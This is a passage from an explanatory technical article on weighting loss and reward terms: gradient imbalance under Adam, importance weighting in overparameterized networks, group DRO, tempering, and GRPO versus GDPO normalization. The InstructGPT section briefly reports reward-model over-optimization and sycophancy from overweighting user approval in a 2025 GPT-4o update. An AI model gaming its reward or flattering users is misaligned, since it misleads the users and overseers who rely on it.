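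Adam removes the problem of units only for parameters that a single term affects. A network with several tasks often has shared layers followed by separate output layers for each task. Elich and colleagues show that a term's weight cancels in its own output layers. In the shared layers, Adam receives the sum of the gradients, and the larger term has already set the direction of that sum. In the one-parameter example, both terms affect θ, so with equal weights Adam still moves it toward 0.98.

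They checked this on a small network with two tasks that measured depth in different units. With the shared layers frozen, multiplying one loss by ten made the initial gradient descent steps in that task's output layers ten times larger, while Adam's steps there stayed the same. When the shared layers were trained too, the scaled and unscaled Adam runs diverged from each other.

A large term can also slow down a small one through Adam's denominator, √v. If one term's gradients at a shared parameter are around 100 and the other's are around 1, √v is about 100. The small term then contributes about a hundredth of the learning rate to each step, whereas by itself it could have moved the parameter by up to the full learning rate.

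In *AdaTask*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2022) measured this kind of dominance separately for every parameter, using each task's share of the squared updates. In an artificial problem where most of one task's coefficients were about ten times as large as the other's, that task had more than 80% of the squared updates at nearly all shared parameters. To test the measure, the researchers added random noise to the 1% of parameters that the larger task dominated most. At the highest noise level, the error rose by 175% on the larger task and by 3% on the smaller one, so these parameters had come to serve mainly one task. Squaring exaggerates the imbalance, though. When gradients are in a ratio of 10 to 1, the larger task has 91% of the summed sizes but 99% of the summed squares.

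### A large loss with a small gradient

The drug company Kimia Therapeutics trains a network to predict how strongly candidate molecules act on certain proteins. The training data come from a quick test of 26,538 compounds at one concentration, a test of 1,616 compounds at several concentrations, and precise measurements of 163 purified compounds. Each test has its own loss, and all three losses affect a set of shared layers.

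Nigam, Amara and colleagues (2026, *D2ML*) describe a diagnostic run with all three weights at 1. The loss for the quick test made up 82.2% of the total loss, averaged over passes 101 to 200 through the data and three random starts. It contributed only 14.5% of the summed gradient sizes in the shared layers.

The gap is possible because adding a constant to a loss raises its share of the total but, as with excess loss, leaves its gradient unchanged. Some losses already include such a constant. The quick test used soft labels, which are probabilities instead of yes or no. If the label is 0.7, even a perfect prediction has a loss of 0.61, and its gradient is zero. This may explain some of the gap, although the paper doesn't examine the cause.

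Balancing the terms by loss share instead of gradient share could make an imbalance worse. The researchers also tried weights inversely proportional to each loss, which lowered the quick test's loss share to 33.8%. But these weights reduce the influence of the quick test, which already had a small gradient share. If the other two losses were about equal, applying them to the unbalanced model would lower the quick test's gradient share from 14.5% to roughly 2%.

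The study can't show whether that would affect the predictions. The diagnostic run used different loss formulas from the main models. Among the main models, the version with loss balancing predicted better than the one without, but the two also differed in architecture and other settings, so the researchers warn that the improvement can't be credited to balancing alone.

### A small gradient with a large effect

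Hospitals count surgical instruments before and after an operation to make sure none are left inside the patient. Bhyri, Quaranto and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Look Spatial Reasoning for Dense Surgical Instrument Counting*, trained a model to count the instruments in photographs. The model's training objective has a classification term for recognizing instrument handles, a location term for their positions and a spacing term for the distances between neighbors.

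With all weights at 1, the gradient sizes in the shared layers were 0.915 for classification, 0.0005 for location and 0.0002 for spacing. The researchers describe the two smaller gradients as 1,000 to 4,000 times weaker and conclude that training effectively ignored those terms. They then raised the location weight to 10 and the spacing weight to 100. By their calculation, the two terms' combined share of the gradient rose from 0.09% to only 0.56%. The average counting error fell from 3.23 instruments per image to 0.88.

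A separate test suggests that the spacing term accounts for a good part of this. When the researchers removed it, the error was 1.81, about twice as high as with the full objective. Yet the spacing term made up only about 0.4% of the total reported gradient size.

The researchers trained with Adam, which may be part of the explanation. Adam scales each parameter's step by that parameter's recent gradients, so a weak term can set the direction of a full-sized step where the classification gradient is close to zero. A gradient share computed over whole layers doesn't show this.

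There are also reasons to doubt the measurements. The classification weight was 1 in both runs, but the size of the classification gradient rose from 0.915 to 28.5, so something besides the weights must have differed. The paper doesn't specify whether the reported sizes include the weights. If they don't, the two smaller terms made up about 28% of the weighted total in the better run, and the result would be much less surprising. The table of results lists the same weights a second time with an error of 2.35, which looks like a misprint. The drop in counting error is easier to trust than the gradient shares.

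### Large gradients in language model training

In the opposite case, a term has a large gradient but improves little. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, a study led by Meta, looked for this in reinforcement learning. They trained three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on questions that a program could grade. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong answer in the right format 0.1, and anything else 0.

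One experiment combined programming, a number puzzle, competition mathematics and questions about financial reports. Another used three math problem sets, ranging from basic arithmetic to very hard problems. The researchers sampled the tasks with equal probability, so each task was in effect a term with the same weight.

Measuring the gradients took some care. A gradient from a small batch is noisy, and squaring it turns the noise into extra size:

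average of ‖ĝ‖² = ‖g‖² + (variance of a single example) / B

g is the true gradient, ĝ is its estimate from a batch of B examples, and ‖ ‖ denotes size. With so many parameters, the last part can be large, so the researchers split each batch in two and multiplied the gradients of the two halves entry by entry. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it cancels on average.

On the 7-billion-parameter model, the squared gradient for arithmetic was up to 33 times as large as for the other math tasks, which makes the gradient itself up to about 5.7 times as large. At that ratio, arithmetic would make up roughly 74% of the three tasks' combined gradient size if the other two were equal. In the mixed experiment, the squared gradient for programming was up to 15 times as large as for competition mathematics.

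The researchers measured learning at a given step as the average training reward shortly after it minus the average shortly before it. Programming had the largest gradients throughout and some of the smallest gains. Arithmetic improved early on, but in the second half of training it had the smallest gains of the three math tasks while still having the largest gradients among them.

### Whether a larger gradient means more to learn

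One could defend such an imbalance by saying that a task with a large gradient has more left to learn, so it should get more of each step. For a single task this is often a reasonable guide. Wu and colleagues cite a standard result for a loss f that meets certain conditions on its shape:

2μ ≤ ‖∇f‖² / (f − f_min) ≤ 2β

The denominator is the gap between the current loss and its minimum, and μ and β are constants that describe how sharply f curves. As the gap closes, the squared gradient has to shrink with it.

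However, the constants differ from task to task, so the comparison between tasks fails. In the two-term example, the ratio is exactly 2a for the first term and 2b for the second, or 200 and 2, so the first term's squared gradient would be 100 times as large even if both terms had the same distance left to fall. The deep networks in the study may not satisfy the conditions behind the formula, but nothing suggests that their tasks would be easier to compare.

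A better version of the defense uses the small-step formula, which implies that a term with a large squared gradient should also improve faster, at least if the terms don't interfere with each other. Arithmetic didn't improve faster, and units can't explain why, because all the tasks used the same reward scale. One partial explanation is that the training method divides the rewards for each question by their spread, which enlarges the gradient on questions that the model nearly always gets right. But the enlargement with 15 of 16 answers correct is only about twice what it is with 8 correct, which is far too little to account for a factor of 33.

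Wu and colleagues also tested the defense by sampling tasks with larger gradients more often, with a minimum of 10% for each task. If tasks with large gradients had the most to gain, average accuracy should have gone up.

| Model | Mixed tasks, equal sampling | Mixed tasks, by gradient | Math tasks, equal sampling | Math tasks, by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 50.5% | 63.3% | 64.2% |
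| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.6% | 46.1% | 55.6% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.0% | 60.5% | 69.7% | 66.0% |

Accuracy fell in five of the six comparisons. The largest drop was 7.2 points, for the 7-billion-parameter model on the hardest math problems. The same model gained 0.4 points on arithmetic, where its accuracy was already above 99%.

Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The researchers repeated the mixed experiment with stronger and weaker versions of the rule. The weakest version, which they describe as nearly identical to equal sampling, still lowered the Llama model's average by 2.9 points, and only one difference in the table is larger than that. *ASTOR* (2026), a later method for training one model on several coding tasks, cites the experiment as showing "no consistent gain", and the results support little more than that.

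The experiment also doesn't show whether the imbalance did any harm, because the researchers didn't test whether shrinking the large gradients would improve the other tasks. They measured gradients only in the last attention block, one of the 36 in the smaller Qwen model, although a check of two other blocks in that model gave the same ranking. Their results cover reinforcement learning on fairly small models and may not carry over to other kinds of training.

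They also don't know where the imbalance comes from. Rewards, advantages and the length of questions and answers didn't explain the differences between tasks. *GoLongRL* (2026) proposes that a task's gradient grows with the variance of its rewards, so that scores with partial credit can dominate scores of 0 or 1. But for a given average between 0 and 1, all-or-nothing scores have the highest possible variance. Partial credit produces more variance mainly on questions where every answer would otherwise get the same score. Meta's tasks also all used the same reward rule, so a difference in the type of score can't explain the factor of 33.

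### When a small gradient share does harm

A term with a small gradient share can lose in two ways. The larger term can push θ in the wrong direction for the smaller one, as in the one-parameter example, or the two gradients can be at right angles, so that a small step for the larger term leaves the smaller one roughly unchanged. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) argues that the gradients of different tasks are nearly at right angles in reinforcement learning. Because training compares each answer with the average of its group, the part of the gradient that all the answers share cancels out, and what remains for one task is mostly unrelated to what remains for another. The tasks interfere much more when a model learns from example answers instead.

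With gradients at right angles, the smaller term loses time. Suppose the two terms have separate parameters:

(100/2)(θ₁ − 1)² + (1/2)(θ₂ + 1)²

Gradient descent becomes unstable for the first term if the learning rate is above 0.02. At 0.01, the first term reaches its minimum in one step, while the second takes 69 steps to halve its distance to its minimum. Both eventually converge, so the imbalance matters only if training stops early. Meta's math runs lasted 100 steps.

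Equalizing gradients during training, as several methods do, doesn't guarantee better results. *Reassessing Global Gradient-Norm Imbalance in BLIP Fine-Tuning Across Physical Domains* (Naseer, Azhar and Mahapatra, 2026) tested this on an image-captioning model. The model has only one loss, so the imbalance was between the part that processes the image and the part that writes the text. Forcing the two parts to have equal gradients per parameter gave the best result in the study on one dataset. On another, with identical settings, it was the worst of the five methods that trained the whole model.

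They also point out that the total size of a gradient grows with the number of parameters. In their model, the text part's total gradient had to be 1.37 times as large for the two parts' gradients to be equal per parameter. Similarly, if one term has a much larger output layer than another, including the output layers in the measurement inflates that term's share of the gradient. The drug-screening and instrument-counting studies avoided this by measuring gradients only in the shared layers.

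## When weights lose their effect on the finished model

When two terms have separate parameters, a small gradient share only costs the weaker term time. Something similar can happen to terms that share all their parameters, if they are losses on different training examples and the network is large enough to fit every example. The weights then affect how training proceeds but may have almost no effect on the finished model. The argument has three premises:

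1. A large network can fit every training example, including the rare ones.
2. A model that brings every loss to zero minimizes the weighted sum for any positive weights.
3. Among the many models that fit everything, training settles on one that doesn't depend on the weights.

In the running example, λ mattered because the available models that made fewer errors on common cases made more on rare ones. A network that gets all 10,000 training examples right avoids this tradeoff. On the training data, the Pareto front shrinks to a single point with no errors in either group, and that point is optimal for every λ. The network may still have memorized the 100 rare examples and do as badly as model A on new patients. Other networks that fit the training data equally well might do much better on those patients, but if premise 3 holds, changing the weights can't make training favor those networks.

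Premise 2 is simple arithmetic. However, the usual classification loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so the outcome depends on where training is heading, which premise 3 covers. The argument also doesn't cover conflicting terms, such as the two squared terms with minima at 1 and −1. For those, the weights determine the minimum of the weighted sum, however long training lasts.

### A case with an exact solution

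Suppose a classifier scores an input with two positive features as u·x₁ − v·x₂. A positive score means "common" and a negative one "rare". The training set has one common example, (1, 0), and one rare example, (0, 1). An example's margin is its score in favor of the right answer, which is u for the common example and v for the rare one. With an exponential loss, a close relative of the usual classification loss, the objective is

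L = a e^(−u) + b e^(−v)

If both parameters start at zero and gradient descent takes very small steps, then after training time t

u = ln(1 + at) and v = ln(1 + bt)

The classifier calls a new input rare if x₂/x₁ is greater than u/v, so this ratio decides every prediction. With equal weights it is always 1. With a = 1 and b = 100, it changes as follows:

| Training time t | u | v | u/v |
|---|---|---|---|
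| 1 | 0.69 | 4.62 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 4.62 | 9.21 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 13.82 | 0.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 18.42 | 0.75 |

The ratio tends to 1, the value for equal weights. The rare example keeps the larger margin, since v − u rises to ln 100, or about 4.6, and stays there. But both margins keep growing, so this difference becomes small relative to them. The ratio approaches 1 very slowly and doesn't reach 0.9 until t is about 10^18. A weight can therefore have a large effect in any training run of practical length, even if it has none in the limit.

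Logit adjustment loses its effect here just as weights do, because subtracting a constant c from a margin multiplies the exponential loss by e^c. For example, an adjustment of ln 99 is the same as a weight of 99.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove a more general result for linear classifiers. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, training tends toward the boundary farthest from the nearest training examples, whatever the weights. Their bound on the remaining distance to that boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps, and the weights affect only the constant factor. If no straight boundary separates the classes, the weights permanently determine part of the solution. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) extends the result for separable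 classes to weights that change during training, as long as they converge to fixed values.

### Byrd and Lipton's experiments

These proofs rely on simplifying assumptions that real networks often violate. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) therefore tested the idea on ordinary networks. In the main experiment, they trained a small image classifier to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each. The class weights ranged from 256:1 to 1:256, and training lasted for 1,000 passes through the data.

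Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the model called dogs. By the end, they had no clear relation to that number. On a typical test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave the same label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. Changing the weight by a factor of thousands seems to have mattered no more than changing the starting point. The comparison slightly favors this conclusion, because the researchers took a majority vote of nine runs for each weighting, which removes some of the randomness.

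The weights still made little difference when the researchers flipped 5% of the labels in each class. The flipped labels made the classes overlap, but the network could fit the wrong labels too. Premise 1 therefore depends on whether the network can memorize its training set, not on how ambiguous the underlying task is.

The experiments also confirm that the weights' effect fades slowly. The models' predictions began to converge long after the models had reached perfect training accuracy. The researchers also fine-tuned the language model BERT, training it further on a smaller dataset, to recognize paraphrases. With the more extreme weights, the share of sentence pairs that BERT classified as paraphrases took over 100 passes through the data to stabilize. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, after which the weights still have much of their effect.

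Removing examples had a more lasting effect than weighting them. When Byrd and Lipton removed some images from one class, the finished model favored the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not correct this. Weighting changes only how much each image counts during training, not which images the network has to fit, as removal does.

### Bringing the trade-off back

Many developers add a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, called an L2 penalty. In the exact example, this adds (μ/2)(u² + v²) to the objective. The margins can no longer grow forever, and training ends where

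u e^u = a/μ and v e^v = b/μ

With a = 1 and b = 100, the final ratio u/v is 0.17 for μ = 1, 0.47 for μ = 0.01 and 0.64 for μ = 0.0001. The weight of 100 now has a permanent effect, but its size depends on μ.

Byrd and Lipton saw the same thing in their networks, but objected that a developer who wants rare cases to count 100 times as much has no obvious way to choose the penalty that achieves this. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, didn't restore the weights' effect. Developers often use it for the same purpose as an L2 penalty, but it doesn't stop the parameters from growing.

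Sagawa and colleagues encountered the problem with group DRO, which minimizes the highest group loss. A model with zero loss on every example minimizes both that objective and the average loss. With standard settings, their networks classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly even in the worst group. On test images of celebrity faces, group DRO and ordinary training had the same worst-group accuracy, 41.1%. On MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, group DRO reached 66.4% and ordinary training 65.7%. The researchers describe the two methods as performing similarly, but on the bird photographs group DRO reached 76.9% and ordinary training 60.0%, a difference that their shared optimum doesn't explain.

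Raising the L2 penalty from 0.0001 to 1 for the birds and 0.1 for the faces prevented the networks from fitting every training image. With ordinary training, accuracy on the worst group of birds, a rare one, fell to 35.7% on the training images and 21.3% on the test images. With group DRO, the figures were 97.5% and 84.6%. The penalty alone didn't protect the rare group. It forced the network to make some errors, and the objective determined which groups those errors affected.

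Stopping early worked as well, and on MultiNLI it was the only one of the two that helped. The researchers also compared the three objectives after tuning the penalty and the stopping point for each:

| Worst-group test accuracy | Ordinary training | Inverse-frequency weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Celebrity faces | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

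Group DRO gained 11 to 41 points over ordinary training. Fixed weights did nearly as well on the images but slightly worse than no weights on MultiNLI, apparently because they overemphasized the rare group. The results depend on having validation data with group labels, which the researchers used to choose when to stop training.

In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) examine what the weights do before they lose their effect. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With the ordinary loss, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits apart by step 183. With inverse-frequency weights, it made balanced progress on all of these distinctions by step 70.

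In a simplified model that can be solved exactly, the network learns to distinguish common classes about √R times as fast as rare ones, where R is the ratio of their sizes. Weights based on the square root of class size cancel this difference. The finished network is the same with or without these weights, so they help only by changing when it learns each class.

### Changing the margin

A different way to make a preference last is to multiply the score inside the loss. Lu, Izzo and colleagues (2022), in *Importance Tempering*, use the loss

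exp(−f_g × margin)

where f_g is a number for group g. A smaller f_g means that examples in the group need a larger margin to reach the same loss. For networks that meet certain conditions, they show that training tends toward a solution of

minimize ‖θ‖ subject to margin ≥ 1/f_g for every example in group g

Training now converges to a solution (or at least a point that satisfies the usual conditions for one) that includes the preference for the rare group.

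In the exact example with equal weights, let f be 1 for the common example and ½ for the rare one. The margins are then u = ln(1 + t) and v = 2 ln(1 + t/4), and u/v tends to ½. But the ratio is above 1 until t = 8, so tempering initially favors the common example. A weight, by contrast, has its largest effect at the start. This suggests that weights suit short training runs and tempering suits long ones.

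On a version of the CIFAR-10 image dataset in which some classes had 100 times as many examples as others, accuracy on the worst class was 21.5% with ordinary training, 33.2% with loss weights and 57.2% with tempering. On the celebrity faces, tempering reached 89.1% in the worst group, against 82.1% for weights and 88.3% for group DRO. On MultiNLI, tempering was slightly behind group DRO, at 75.9% against 77.7%. The developer still has to tune f_g by hand, because the best value depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the group sizes.

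*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) replaces the exponential with a loss that falls more slowly, like a power of the margin. If the loss in the exact example is 1/(1 + u) for the common case and 1/(1 + v) for the rare one, a weight of 100 makes u/v tend to the cube root of 1/100, or about 0.22. The weights therefore lose their effect because of the shape of the standard loss as well as the size of the network.

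Once the effect is restored, the developer must again choose which group to favor. Lai and Muthukumar (2024), in *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error*, study margin adjustments in a linear model that fits all its training data. Requiring a larger margin for the rare group improves worst-group accuracy but lowers average accuracy. In their simulation, when the margin was too large, the common group became the one with the lowest accuracy.

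### Whether larger models help small groups

If weights lose their effect because networks memorize the training data, larger networks should do worse on rare groups. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found this with inverse-frequency weights in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020). On the celebrity faces, their narrowest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% in training and 25.6% on test images. Wide networks had no training errors but a worst-group test error above 60%, even though their average error was lower.

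One proposed explanation is that training favors solutions that require little memorization. Most blond people in the dataset are women, so a network can use gender as a shortcut and memorize the few blond men. A small network can't memorize them, and heavy weights keep it from ignoring them, so it has to learn what blond hair looks like. In simulations, larger models did better on the worst group when the groups were equal in size or the shortcut was removed, which supports this explanation. Discarding most of the common examples also helped. A large network trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small one trained on all of it.

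*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) studied models trained without weights. Across several types of network, larger models never did worse on the worst group, and larger pretrained models did better on the bird photographs and MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues had also reported in 2020 that unweighted models do badly on rare groups at any size. The two sets of results are mostly compatible, despite appearing to conflict, because a large network can lose the benefit of the weights without becoming worse than an unweighted one.

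The question is also unsettled in theory. Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, prove that increasing model size always helps the smaller group in a simplified network with a random first layer, but find that it can hurt that group in plain linear regression. In both models, the two groups have identically distributed inputs, so neither model contains a shortcut like gender.

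Lu and colleagues claim to refute the memorization account by showing that large models do help when tempering is used. On the celebrity faces, weighting worked best at a network width of 20, with a worst-group accuracy of 85.0%, and tempering worked best at a width of 100, with 86.7%. This is thin evidence, because the difference is 1.7 points over two runs, and they stopped each run at its best point, while the 2020 experiments trained to the end. Tempering also changes how much margin a memorized example needs, so its success fits the memorization account quite well.

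In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained models with 3 to 101 million parameters, balancing the classes, such as blond and not blond, without using group labels. On the celebrity faces and a dataset of online comments, giving the smaller class more weight or sampling it more often made worst-group accuracy collapse during long training, until it was no better than without balancing. With a balancing method that suited the dataset, larger models generally did better, by up to 12 points among models that fit all the training data and up to 40 among those that didn't.

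The 40-point gain came from MultiNLI, which BERT never fitted completely. LaBonte and colleagues conclude that modern language datasets are complex enough to prevent a perfect fit. But the BERT model that Sagawa and colleagues trained in 2019 got 99.9% of its MultiNLI training examples right, which leaves very little for the weights to trade off.

### When the model cannot fit everything

Premise 1 clearly fails when a developer retrains only the last layer of a large network, a cheap way to correct its treatment of rare cases. The last layer often has fewer parameters than there are examples, so it can't fit them all. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that weights keep their effect here but have to be larger than the inverse-frequency rule suggests. For a squared loss and bell-shaped data, the weight that gives two classes equal error is

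ρ = r + (r − 1) × δ / (2π − δ)

where r is the ratio of common to rare examples, π is the share of rare examples, and δ is the number of features entering the last layer divided by the number of examples.

In the running example, with the rare cases as their own class, r is 99 and π is 0.01. With 100 features, δ is 0.01 and the required weight is 197, about twice the inverse-frequency weight. With 150 features, the required weight is 393. Once the number of features reaches 200, twice the number of rare examples, no weight makes the errors equal. The effect of weights therefore weakens gradually as the model grows relative to the data. The researchers saw the same pattern on real photographs, where smaller training sets needed larger weights.

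Large language models are usually far from fitting everything during pretraining, because they see most of their text only once. Their loss also can't reach zero when the same words can have different continuations. Suppose a phrase appears 99 times with one continuation in common sources and once with another in a rare source. If the model can't tell the sources apart, the weighted loss is lowest when the probability of the rare continuation is

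p = w / (99 + w)

where w is the weight of the rare source. This is 1% for w = 1 and 50% for w = 99, and further training doesn't move it. A network that memorized the surrounding text could escape this trade-off, but it would probably need many passes through the data. Weights in pretraining should therefore have a lasting effect. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes reweighting as one of the most prominent tools for adjusting training data, although popularity alone doesn't show that it works.

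Fine-tuning lies in between, since the datasets are smaller and developers may go through them several times. Weights still have an effect in recent experiments. In *LaSeR* (2025), a language model with 7 billion parameters learned to judge its own answers during reinforcement learning. Weighting the loss by class reduced its bias toward the more frequent class, while its reasoning accuracy remained high. The model writes new answers throughout such training, so it can't easily memorize a fixed set.

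*Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reduced the share of mathematics in Tulu 3, a fine-tuning collection that is about half mathematics, and increased the share of other skills. This lowered the overall loss on held-out data. But it also changed which examples the model saw, and Byrd and Lipton's experiments with removed images suggest that the effects of such changes last longer than those of loss weights.

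*PriFT* (2026) gives more direct evidence about loss weights, in this case for individual tokens. The weights depend on the probabilities that a model assigns to the tokens, and the experiments compared different models as the source. Weights from the original pretrained model gave better results than weights from the model being trained, which drifted quickly. Fine-tuning the source model on just 2,000 examples before freezing it was enough to lower performance substantially. Since changing the source of the weights changed the results, the weights did affect the finished model.

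## Summed rewards in language model training

Reward weights should keep their effect in reinforcement learning because there is no fixed training set to memorize. But two things often weaken that effect. One reward may be so easy to earn that the model maximizes it at any plausible weight, and the training method may rescale the rewards after the developer has weighted them.

### InstructGPT's three terms

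OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had an objective with three terms. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives it, in outline, as

average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ × average of log π(z)

Training maximizes this expression, where x is a customer's prompt, y is the model's response and z is a passage from the original pretraining data. π stands for the model's current probabilities, and π₀ for its probabilities before reinforcement learning.

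The first term, r, comes from a reward model, a separate network trained on human rankings to predict which responses people prefer. The second is a penalty for drifting from the original model. It limits over-optimization, in which the model produces responses that get high scores from the reward model but that people don't prefer. The third term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text, which protects its general ability.

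The weights were β = 0.02 and γ = 27.8, but they multiply terms with different scales. β is easier to interpret. If training makes a response 1,000 times as likely as before, the penalty is 0.02 × log 1,000, or about 0.14. On the reward model's scale, a lead of 0.14 means a labeler would prefer the higher-scoring response about 53% of the time. A small gain in approval can therefore offset the penalty for a large change in the model's behavior.

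Without the third (pretraining) term, the models got worse at several public tests, including the reading comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP. The researchers first considered a simpler fix, increasing β to keep the model closer to its starting point, but this lowered the reward substantially and never fully restored the test scores. With the pretraining term, they found a value of γ that reversed the declines on both tests with only a small drop in reward, although the InstructGPT models still scored below GPT-3 on both. The term hardly changed the labelers' preferences, so the researchers would have had no reason to include it based on the main metric alone.

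The team set the pretraining term's sampling rate separately from its weight, γ, and used eight pretraining examples for every response in reinforcement learning. When they used four with the same γ, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training.

One important trade-off was outside the formula. When labelers ranked responses for training, they gave priority to helpfulness, while in the final evaluations they gave priority to truthfulness and harmlessness. The labeling instructions had in effect set weights inside r, and no choice of β or γ could adjust them. (Too much weight on user approval can produce a flatterer, as an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o did in 2025.)

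### Group relative policy optimization

InstructGPT's training method needed an additional network to predict how much reward to expect from each response. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, gets by without one. It compares several responses to the same prompt:

1. The model writes a group of G responses to one prompt.
2. Each response gets a total reward, r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …
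3. The procedure converts each total into an advantage, A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group). The standard deviation measures how spread out the totals are.
4. Training raises the probability of every token in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage. A limit removes the incentive to move a token's probability by more than about 20% in one round.

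For example, if one of four responses is correct and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The correct response gets an advantage of 1.5 and the others get −0.5 each. If the responses are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

With a single reward, the division in step 3 only affects how much one prompt counts relative to another, but it can also cancel the effect of the weights when there are several rewards.

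### How different totals produce the same advantages

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study by the chip company NVIDIA, illustrates the problem with two responses and two rewards. Each reward is 0 or 1, so each response's total runs from 0 to 2. Totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.707 and 0.707. Totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages, even though the better response now meets both criteria instead of one. Totals of 1 and 2 also give the same advantages. In a group of two, GRPO keeps only which response scored higher.

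Suppose one of two responses is correct but too long, and the other is wrong but short. If correctness has a weight of 1, any length weight below 1 gives the same advantages, whether it is 0.99 or 0.01.

Larger groups preserve more detail, but the weights can still vanish. If all 16 answers to an easy question are correct, correctness adds the same amount to every total, and subtracting the mean removes it. Only length still varies:

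A = (w × length reward − w × mean) / (w × standard deviation)

The length weight w cancels. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same cancellation for a small bonus that the developer adds to the main reward. Even if the bonus is too small to change which answers rank highest overall, it produces full-sized advantages when every answer in a group gets the same main reward.

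### Normalizing each reward separately

NVIDIA's alternative, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), changes the order of the steps. It normalizes each reward within the group first, and only then applies the weights and adds:

A_k = (r_k − mean of r_k) / (standard deviation of r_k)

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …

A final step rescales the sums over the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the training steps larger. Some runs failed to converge without this step.

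In the two-response example, totals of 0 and 1 still give ±0.707, while 0 and 2 now give ±1.414. Contrary to the researchers' claim, GDPO with equal weights produces no signal for three responses that each total 1, if the first reward is (1, 1, 0) and the second (0, 0, 1). The two sets of normalized values are exact opposites and add up to zero.

The more important difference is that GDPO gives extra credit for whatever is rare within a group. Suppose that only the first of four responses is correct and only the second and third are short enough:

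| Response | Total reward | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, too long | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Wrong, short | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Wrong, short | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Wrong, too long | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

GRPO treats the only correct answer and the two short ones alike, while GDPO prefers the correct one.

GDPO also removes differences in scale between rewards. *Decomposer* (2026), a system that converts sheet music into computer programs, uses GDPO because rewards with a large variance can dominate a plain sum even when the other rewards have substantial weights.

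But GDPO pushes hardest against violations of a criterion when the model has almost mastered it, because violations are then rare. Suppose that eight of 16 responses are correct and only one, a correct one, is too long. GDPO gives that response 0.97 for correctness and −3.75 for length, a total of −2.78. Under GRPO with equal weights, its advantage is −0.85. The larger penalty is helpful if the remaining violations are serious, but it can waste effort if they aren't.

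### An easy reward and a hard one

Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, where a model has to request the right software function with the right inputs. They trained each of two Qwen2.5 models five times with GRPO and five times with GDPO. On average, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO, and the share of its outputs in the correct format was 76.3% with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO. The 3-billion-parameter model gained less from GDPO, with increases of 1.7 percentage points in accuracy and 0.6 in correct format.

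The mathematics experiments used models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and two competing rewards of equal weight, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. With both GRPO and GDPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 of 500 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness later recovered, more strongly with GDPO, but with GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

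GDPO had higher final accuracy than GRPO in 10 of the 15 comparisons, lower in four and the same in one. It also produced fewer responses over the limit in all 15. On AIME, a hard high school competition, all three models were less accurate after training with either method. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 55.4% to 50.2% with GRPO and 53.1% with GDPO, but the share of its AIME responses over the limit also fell, from 85.6% to 2.1% with GRPO and 0.2% with GDPO.

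A developer who finds that trade too costly would naturally lower the length weight. Liu and colleagues tried this on the 7-billion-parameter model, and also tried a conditioned reward, which grants the length reward only if the answer is correct. The table shows the share of AIME responses over the limit:

| Length weight | GRPO, plain | GDPO, plain | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
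| 1 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 38.3% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 51.2% | 32.8% |

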